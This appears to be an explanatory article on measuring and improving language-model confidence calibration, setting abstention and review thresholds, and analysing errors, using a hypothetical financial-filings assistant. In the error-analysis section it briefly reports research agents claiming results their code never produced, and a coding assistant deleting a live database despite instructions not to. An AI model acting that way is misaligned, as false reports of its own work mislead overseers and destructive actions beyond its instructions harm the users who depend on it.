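|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom three models in the table all did worse than the honest guesser. Claude Opus 4.1's stated confidence was still better than a constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was no better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was much worse.

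ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model. However, the two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and the difference between Claude's ECE (0.069) and Gemini's (0.086) is smaller than the variation between runs. The human volunteer's results are better evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate. The volunteer's accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than Gemini's, but their Brier score was almost the same and their ECE was lower, at 0.053.

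Newer models have replaced all 15, and their results depend heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell AI-made portraits from photographs. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. Of the models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence about six points below its accuracy.

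GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was much less reliable on questions like those put to the filings assistant. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, many of which required combining several documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right only about 82% of the time. On an easier chart-reading test, it stated about the same confidence and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder held only the relevant documents. The folder test had only 41 questions, so its exact figures are uncertain.

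A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was even more overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, so a calibrated model would have solved about 54, but this one solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

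Khaitan and colleagues' selection of problems probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. They included only problems that the model rated at 50% or more, which keeps those whose difficulty it underestimated and leaves out those it overestimated. The ratings were more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The area under the curve was 0.714, but with only nine successes, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

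On some tasks, stated confidence does not even tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify the teenage author of an answer. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to being right or was higher for wrong answers. Models can also be overconfident when they check other models' outputs for errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol this task in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, and the two models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

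*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on forecasting, using 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled only after the models' training had ended. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.120, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 0.395. Only one model had a better Brier score than always predicting the overall frequency of the outcomes. These models are a year old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

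GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence ranged from nearly perfectly calibrated on portraits to about 16 points too high on financial documents, so a calibration figure published for one use is a poor guide to another. The owner of the filings assistant has to measure calibration on the questions the assistant is asked, and measure it again after changing the model.

### Internal signs that an answer is right

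A model can state its confidence poorly even when it has the information to do better. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with internal activity in three open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly. They then trained a probe to predict this rate from the hidden state just before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's actual accuracy was 0.80.

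Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are at right angles, to −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 throughout the network. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than the internal signal that predicts whether the model will be right.

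Asking for an answer and a confidence together made this worse. The similarity between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. Miao and Ungar estimated the similarity slightly differently for this comparison. It may therefore be better to ask for the confidence in a separate request, although nobody has shown that the same effect occurs in large commercial models.

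Miao and Ungar also changed the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the hidden state while the model writes. They chose the multiple for each question so that the stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5. The practical benefit is limited because the method averages 50 responses per question, and anyone with the access needed for steering could use the probe's estimate directly.

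### Training models to state better confidence

Training can make the internal signal available to users who see only text. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and state its confidence, then replaced each stated number with a probe's estimate. In one example, the model stated a confidence of 85 that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe's estimate was 66. Xi and colleagues then trained the base version of the model on the edited responses. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, the ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and the area under the curve rose from 0.715 to 0.783.

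Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the stated numbers with the model's actual success rate on each question. This label is more accurate than the probe's estimate, but the resulting model was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar questions. They suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they come from the model's own hidden state. Some of the variation in success rates is not reflected in that state, so the model can only memorise it question by question.

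Reinforcement learning offers a way to train confidence without a probe. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its stated confidence p:

reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence p is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. This is equivalent to giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error used in the Brier score. Training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant confidence of 0.358 would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model must have learned to separate some right answers from wrong ones as well as to lower its stated confidence.

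Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The ECE fell, but the area under the curve did not rise. They attribute this to the model rarely stating low confidence, since reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

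Their remedy is to add a training stage before reinforcement learning, using responses with confidence values spread evenly from low to high. Each value is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

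Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B also shows why training needs examples of low confidence. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and the area under the curve for its stated confidence was 0.554, compared with 0.837 for the best probe. Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the area fell to 0.509. Adding the questions it usually got wrong, which was not in the plan, raised the area to 0.774. However, the retrained model stated either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Anyone who trains a model to state better confidence should therefore check that its answers haven't got worse.

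Errors that a model makes consistently are hard to detect with any of these methods. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source they tested, including the probe and the retrained model. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the model, such as the filing itself, to find errors like these.

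## Deciding when to accept, check or decline an answer

Once the owner of the filings assistant knows how often answers at each confidence level are right, they have to decide whether the assistant should give an answer straight to the user, pass it to a reviewer first, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The threshold for answering

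Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstention, which means declining instead of guessing, earns 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is:

q − (1 − q) × L

This is better than the zero for abstaining only when:

q > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

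The penalty depends on how people use the answers. Suppose a right answer saves an analyst ten minutes of looking for a figure, and a wrong one wastes 35 minutes. A point is then worth ten minutes, the penalty L is 3.5, and the threshold is 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.78.

The assistant states a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60, but only 90%, 76% and 47% of the answers in these groups, respectively, are right. An owner who trusts the stated values will accept the 0.80 group, but one who has recalibrated them against marked answers will use 0.76 for that group and not accept it. The table gives the total score for 1,000 questions under three penalties.

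| Answers given | Share of questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score if L = 0.5 | Score if L = 3.5 | Score if L = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence of 0.95 | 60% | 10% | 510 | 330 | −2,340 |
| Stated confidence of 0.80 or more | 85% | 14.1% | 670 | 310 | −5,030 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 700 | 100 | −8,800 |

When L is 3.5, recalibration raises the score by 20 points, and answering everything scores 230 points less than the best choice. The expected loss from accepting an answer below the threshold is (1 + L) times its distance from the threshold. The 0.80 group's accuracy is less than two percentage points below the threshold, so accepting those answers lowers the score only slightly. The 0.60 group's accuracy is 31 percentage points below, and accepting its 150 answers lowers the score by 210 points.

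The other two penalties correspond to uses described earlier. An analyst who is only choosing which companies to read about loses five minutes to a wrong figure, so L is 0.5 and the assistant should answer everything. In a report for investors, a wrong figure takes an eight-hour day to correct, so L is 48 and the threshold is 98%. None of the assistant's answers meet that threshold, so none should be used unchecked.

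### Sending an answer to a reviewer

If a reviewer needs three minutes to read an answer, each review costs 0.3 points. Suppose that the reviewer only accepts or rejects, and that a rejected answer earns nothing. The expected score of a reviewed answer, with r for the cost of the review and the reviewer's true-positive and false-positive rates as TPR and FPR, is:

q × TPR − (1 − q) × L × FPR − r

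A perfect reviewer accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so reviewing an answer scores q − 0.3 on average. When L is 3.5, a review is worthwhile for any answer with a 30% to 91% chance of being right. All three groups fall in that range, and reviewing all 1,000 answers scores 500.

Real reviewers miss errors and reject some right answers. If this one accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the range narrows to between 61% and 88%. The owner should then accept the 0.95 group unread, send the 0.80 group to the reviewer and decline the 0.60 group. This policy scores about 394 and takes 12.5 hours of reading. Reading everything would take 50 hours and score only 320, less than accepting the 0.95 group and declining the rest.

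The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches errors at the same rate in every group. Errors the assistant makes with high confidence may be harder for a person to spot, so the owner should plant known errors at each confidence level and measure the catch rates separately.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A test that reports only accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its confidence threshold for answering is also zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it declines. In their 2026 paper linking generation to classification, they prove that under such scoring a model never does best by abstaining, whatever it believes about the answer.

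In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses models to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

Developers choose models and training methods partly by their accuracy on benchmarks. A method that replaces many wrong guesses and a few right ones with abstentions lowers accuracy, so it appears to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding hallucination benchmarks will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Reporting calibration error as well would not solve the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated.

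### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have long subtracted points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite work by C. K. Chow from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. But evaluators of language models usually apply the penalty only during scoring, so the model can't take it into account when it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. For a penalty of 3, the question can say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that "I don't know" gets 75% of the credit. The two versions create the same incentives, because subtracting 0.75 from the second version's scores of 1 (correct), 0.75 ("I don't know") and 0 (wrong), then dividing by 0.25, gives the first version's scores of 1, 0 and −3.

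The idea was tested on four models using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with and without a simple consistency check. For the check, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
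|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it reduced their errors. With a penalty for errors, the developer would keep the check, even if the models weren't told about the penalty. Telling the models about the penalty let them adjust to it, which raised every model's score even without the check and helped Grok 4 about as much as the check did.

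Kalai and colleagues also tested stated penalties of 0, 3 and 9, and the check improved the scores each time. Declining is pointless when the penalty is zero, and they used a different check there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, which shows that a second attempt helps a little but not that declining helps.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the stated scoring made a question worth answering only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Newer models have replaced all four.

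Telling models how their answers will be scored can also reverse their ranking. In Kalai and colleagues' run of SimpleQA, o4-mini again beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%, when no scoring rule was stated. When the models were told there was no penalty for wrong answers and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it declined more often, not because it was less able to answer.

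Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users seldom state a penalty, so tests without one are closer to real use. The owner of the filings assistant could put a penalty in its standing instructions, but the negative scores suggest that a model would still not decline often enough. The owner would therefore also need a threshold based on measured results.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

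Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version (1.1) of AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall mentioned earlier. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The test has three measures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

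hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score has a penalty of 1, so a model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. A model with an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70% gives wrong answers to 70% of the remaining 31.6%, or about 22% of all questions. A model that got 99% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

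The rate can also rise sharply when a model changes little. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. These figures imply that the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score stayed level.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, a model's score can fall when it answers more questions correctly and no more incorrectly. Suppose a model gets 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, then correctly answers another 1% that it used to decline. Its hallucination rate rises from 68.8% to 71.0%, because the same wrong answers are now a larger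 share of the questions it doesn't get right. The higher hallucination rate subtracts slightly more from the index than the higher accuracy adds.

In the Artificial Analysis results described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead in accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

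Models have improved a great deal at this test since it launched, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were wrong more often than right and that the best scored only slightly above zero. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so comparing current scores with the original ones probably understates the progress.

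Users with a different penalty for wrong answers can work out their own ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 (68% right, 22% wrong) scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon (59% right, 5% wrong) only if the penalty is below about 0.5. At the filings assistant's penalty of 3.5, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 43 and Fable 5.1 about −9. This assumes that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but either might decline more often if told the penalty was high.

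### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and declines the rest. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those questions. An organisation may find it easier to set a limit on that error rate than to assign a value to L.

The threshold that did best on a marked sample may have done so by luck, but a statistical test can limit that risk. Suppose the owner of the filings assistant will tolerate 15% wrong answers among those accepted, and has marked all 1,000 answers. For each possible threshold, the owner calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 15%. For the 0.95 group, with 60 errors in 600 answers, the chance is less than one in 1,000. For the top two groups together, with 120 errors in 850, it is about 25%. Accepting all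 the answers would exceed the limit, because 20% are wrong.

Each extra threshold tested is another chance to approve a bad one by luck. To keep the overall risk of that below 10% across three thresholds, the owner can require the risk for each to be below a third of that, or 3.3%. Only the 0.95 threshold passes. The top two groups have an observed error rate of 14.1%, which is within the limit, but the evidence is too weak to approve them. That would take about 5,500 accepted answers with the same error rate.

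Even with that evidence, accepting both groups might be a mistake. A limit on the error rate applies to the average across all accepted answers, so a group with few errors can offset one with more. At a penalty of 3.5, adding the 0.80 group keeps the average error rate under 15% but lowers the score from 330 to 310. An owner who knows the penalty should use it to choose among the thresholds that pass.

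Conformal methods use ranking to guarantee a limit on the share of wrong answers accepted. Suppose the owner has 99 answers marked wrong and accepts a new answer only if its confidence is above the fifth highest of theirs. If the new answer is wrong and comes from the same source as the 99, its confidence is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. Ties can only lower the chance of accepting it. On average, the rule therefore accepts at most 5% of wrong answers, however poorly calibrated the confidence is. In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal methods to abstention by language models.

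This version limits the false-positive rate, but precision still depends on how often the assistant is right. The guarantee can also be useless. The filings assistant gives its highest confidence, 0.95, to 30% of its wrong answers, so the fifth highest of the 99 would almost certainly be 0.95. No answer could score higher, so the assistant would decline everything. The owner would need a source of confidence scores that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

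Both methods assume that new questions resemble the marked ones, that the marks are right, and that nobody changes the assistant or the source of its confidence scores. If users start asking harder questions, the guarantee no longer holds, and the confidence scores may not show this.

### How many expert evaluations automation needs

The threshold for accepting an answer is harder to choose when the generator can try again. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) examines systems in which one model answers, a second scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, and the first can then revise. The system releases the first answer that reaches a required score, and sends the question to an expert if none does within the allowed number of attempts. Lowering the required score or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of questions the system answers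 without an expert, but it can raise or lower the error rate among released answers. That error rate therefore can't be inferred from how many answers pass.

Cho and Sun's method has experts mark the answers that each rule would release. For each trial question, it picks a score requirement at random, runs the system until an answer meets it, and gives that answer to an expert. It then tests each rule against the tolerated error rate, correcting for the number of rules tested, and selects the passing rule that handles the most questions. If no rule passes, experts answer every question.

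The test used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with GPT-5.4 mini answering and GPT-6 Luna scoring the answers. It allowed an error rate of up to 5% among released answers and a 10% risk of approving a rule that exceeds this limit. Revision raised accuracy from 53.6% on the first attempt to 88.7% on the tenth, still short of the 95% needed to release every answer. A rule that relied only on GPT-6 Luna's scores, releasing an answer after five scores in a row of at least 0.95, handled 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong, which is above the 5% limit.

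With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials, but with 5,000 it approved the same rule in 29 of 30. That rule, which requires a perfect score within ten attempts, handled 25% of new questions, and 1.2% of its answers were wrong. The method needed so many evaluations partly because perfect scores are rare. The experts spent most of their effort on answers that had passed one of the two lower score requirements, and only about one evaluation in eight concerned the approved rule.

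The number of evaluations needed depends mainly on the margin between a rule's true error rate and the tolerated one. Halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. In a simulation, 600 were enough for a margin of five percentage points, while a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this relationship. Running the models more often shows how many answers pass, but experts still have to mark answers to measure errors, because two systems can pass the same number of answers and make different numbers of errors.

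On 1,676 harder questions, the method approved no rule in any of 30 trials with a tolerance of 5%, even with 800 evaluations. With a tolerance of 10%, it approved a rule in 22 of the 30. The rule's observed error rate was only 1.5%, so the method failed to approve it at 5% because there was too little evidence, not because the rule made too many errors.

Cho and Sun graded these answers with the benchmark's answer key and a revised grading program, checked the results against the financial reports with help from an AI coding tool, and reviewed ambiguous cases themselves. No panel of experts marked the answers. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions that had no clear answer, though real users ask such questions and experts may disagree about them.

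At three minutes each, 5,000 evaluations would take the filings assistant's reviewer 250 hours. If the assistant then released a quarter of its answers unread, the reviewer would recover that time after about 20,000 questions. The evaluations add much less work if they cover real users' questions that the reviewer would have checked anyway. But the owner has to repeat the evaluations after changing either model, so the method suits a system that will stay the same for a long time.

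## Finding out what kinds of error occur and why

A threshold keeps some wrong answers from reaching users, but the assistant still produces them. To reduce its errors, the owner has to know which kinds it makes and what causes each. Error analysis means reading failed outputs, sorting them by kind and cause, and counting each kind.

### Reading the failures

The owner of the filings assistant draws 100 of its 200 wrong answers at random. The owner reads each one in full, along with the question, the filing and any record of the steps the assistant took, because the answer alone can hide the fault. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents that carry out research projects, notes that an agent may report a result its own code doesn't produce, or describe a method that, according to its logs, it never ran.

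For each failure, the owner writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong. If the assistant opened last year's filing, copied the revenue correctly and then calculated a growth rate from it, the note should be "opened the wrong filing", because that mistake made the growth rate wrong. People are fairly consistent in finding where a failure started. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three readers independently looked for the earliest step in each failed run where someone could have corrected the run. All three chose the same step 74% of the time, and at least two agreed 96% of the time.

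The owner groups the notes into categories only after writing them. Of the 100 failures, 45 use the wrong fiscal year, 25 have the wrong unit, 20 give an invented figure and 10 have some other fault. A second person then sorts the same failures using only the written definitions, to test whether the definitions are clear. Judging by the sample, about 90 of the 200 errors involve the wrong year, give or take 14. The difference between the number of wrong units and invented figures is small enough that it could be due to chance.

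### Weighting by harm

In the earlier example of an analyst who looks up figures, a wrong answer wasted 35 minutes on average, but the time wasted might differ greatly between the categories of error.

| Kind of error | Failures read | Minutes wasted by each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fiscal year | 45 | 20 | 900 |
| Wrong unit | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Invented figure | 20 | 115 | 2,300 |
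| Something else | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 3,500 |

An analyst sees almost immediately that a large retailer can't have revenue of $4 million, but may spend two hours looking for the source of an invented figure. Invented figures make up a fifth of the errors but cause two thirds of the harm.

A program that compares each figure with the previous year's would catch most of the wrong units, which account for a quarter of the errors but only 3% of the wasted time. Searching the filing for the line the assistant quotes is just as easy and would catch most of the invented figures. Neither check would catch many figures from the wrong year, because those appear in the filing and are about the right size.

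The order depends on how people use the answers. If a program copies the figures straight into a valuation, nobody sees the thousandfold error, and wrong units may become the most harmful kind. A severe failure also deserves attention even if it is the only one in its category. Rabanser and colleagues describe how engineers in fields such as aviation assess the probability and the consequences of a failure separately, since a part that seldom fails may still be unacceptable if its failures are catastrophic. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted an entire live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

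### Errors made with high confidence

Of the assistant's 200 wrong answers, 60 have a stated confidence of 0.95. The earlier policy accepts answers with this confidence unread, so these 60 reach the user. The owner should therefore count each kind of error separately at each confidence level.

| Kind of error | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fiscal year | 22 | 13 | 10 | 45 |
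| Wrong unit | 5 | 8 | 12 | 25 |
| Invented figure | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Most of the confident errors involve the wrong year, perhaps because the assistant correctly copied a clearly labelled line. At 0.95, wrong years waste 440 minutes and invented figures waste 230, so the order reverses again. An owner who follows this policy should work on wrong years first, even though invented figures do more harm overall.

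Training can turn confident errors into uncertain ones, which a confidence threshold can then filter out. Guo and colleagues did this with the reward for accurate confidence described earlier. The share of their small Llama model's wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards, while the total number of wrong answers barely changed, from 1,672 to 1,611.

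The trained model's confidence in right answers fell as well. In a test of 500 questions, it stated a confidence of at least 0.7 on only 62, and its attempts at those were right 78% of the time. Before training, its attempts at high-confidence questions were right 24% of the time. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 would get few from the trained model but could rely on them far more. The main experiments covered only factual questions and a model with eight billion parameters.

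Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. With a probe to select which markers to act on, this method flagged 88% of the wrong answers in a held-out set, up from 15% before training. About one in six flagged answers was correct. The markers might also help someone doing error analysis choose where to start reading, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

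### Separating causes that look alike

The label "wrong fiscal year" describes an error but not its cause. Suppose a user asks for a retailer's 2024 revenue, and the retailer's fiscal year ends in January. The question may have caused the error because it is ambiguous: "2024" could mean the year that ended in January 2024 or January 2025. Or the assistant might have failed to find the newer filing, read the wrong column of the right table, or read both columns correctly and then reasoned badly about which to use.

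The owner can test these explanations by asking the 45 questions again with one change at a time.

| Change | Cause it tests | Answers now right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chance | 5 of 45 |
| The question gives the exact dates of the fiscal year | Ambiguous question | 31 of 45 |
| The correct page comes with the question | Missing information | 9 of 45 |
| A plain list of labelled figures replaces the table | Misread source | 12 of 45 |

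If an answer is still wrong with all three changes in place, the most likely cause is faulty reasoning. The unchanged run is needed because the owner chose these questions because they had been answered wrongly, and some will be answered correctly on a second attempt even with no changes. Without that run, the nine correct answers in the third row would look like stronger evidence of missing information than they are.

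Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* to study groups of models that discuss a question before answering. They gave the same questions to set-ups that differed in only one respect. Letting the models retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group size from three models to seven made no significant difference. Many of the failures therefore came from missing information, which more discussion did not make up for.

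A clearer request doesn't always prevent an error. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked a team of software-writing agents for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day. The agents built one with a fixed word list, and did so again after the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, so the vague wording was not the only cause.

Sometimes the question is faulty. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested 12 models on mathematics problems in several languages. One problem asks what percentage of some animals have spots. In the original, each of a man's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key still had 89%, although the translated text supports 11%, and no model got the problem right in either language. Of 32 answers to this problem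 and a variant of it, a model that sorted the errors attributed 27 to one reasoning failure. Native speakers attributed only four to it in one round and eight in the other. When every model fails the same question, it makes sense to check the question before blaming the models.

### Categories that other people can apply

Cemri and colleagues produced a widely used list of the ways teams of agents fail. They read more than 150 records of agents at work, without fixing the categories in advance, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification or design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. When the readers first tested the definitions, they agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and tried again on new records, where kappa was 0.92 and then 0.84. On systems that had not been used to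 build the list, it was 0.79. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* comes with more than 1,600 records sorted by kind of failure.

The tests on new records matter because the categories could fit little beyond the sample they came from. Agreement on records that the readers had already discussed would have been almost no evidence that the categories work on others. Pitre and colleagues tested their categories differently. For each of 200 failed runs, three people described what had gone wrong in their own words before seeing the list of categories, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed categories on it. The owner of the filings assistant can run the same test on some of the 100 errors that nobody has read yet.

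Reading outputs can also change people's minds about what counts as an error. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners judge a model's attempts to extract names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. One participant hadn't considered whether the model could take a company's name from a hashtag until some outputs did so.

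Some of this drift is learning, but some may be a lowering of standards. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but decided that most would be enough after seeing how often the model failed. The owner of the filings assistant might likewise come to accept rounded figures just because the assistant gives so many. One safeguard is to ask whether a user who had never seen the outputs would agree to the change. If so, the owner should rewrite the criterion and re-mark the earlier answers. One of the nine practitioners instead kept giving bad grades to outputs they no longer thought were bad, just to be consistent. After making this decision, the owner should keep the criterion fixed while measuring the error rate on new questions.

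### Having a model sort the errors

Reading 100 failures at five minutes each takes over eight hours, so developers with thousands of failures often have a model sort them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets this way. The paper recommends creating new categories to understand one system and using a fixed list for comparisons over time.

Beesetty's experiment shows that automated sorting can be very unreliable. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the mathematics answers and sorted the wrong ones. One category covered answers in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Claude and native speakers agreed almost perfectly about which answers were right (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all about which errors belonged in this category (0.09). The category was usable, since two people who sorted the same errors independently had a kappa of 0.66,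 though both had seen the same example of it and might have agreed less without it. When Claude received the people's instructions word for word, its agreement with the second person rose to 0.64, excluding errors that either of them marked as unclear.

The counts also depended on the order in which the program tested for each category. Half of the errors fitted more than one category, and the program assigned each of them to the first match. The category's share of all errors ranged from 26% to 76% depending on that order. The filings assistant's errors can overlap too, for example when it takes last year's figure and also gets the unit wrong. The owner can either file each error under the first thing that went wrong, or count it in every category that applies and let the total exceed 100%.

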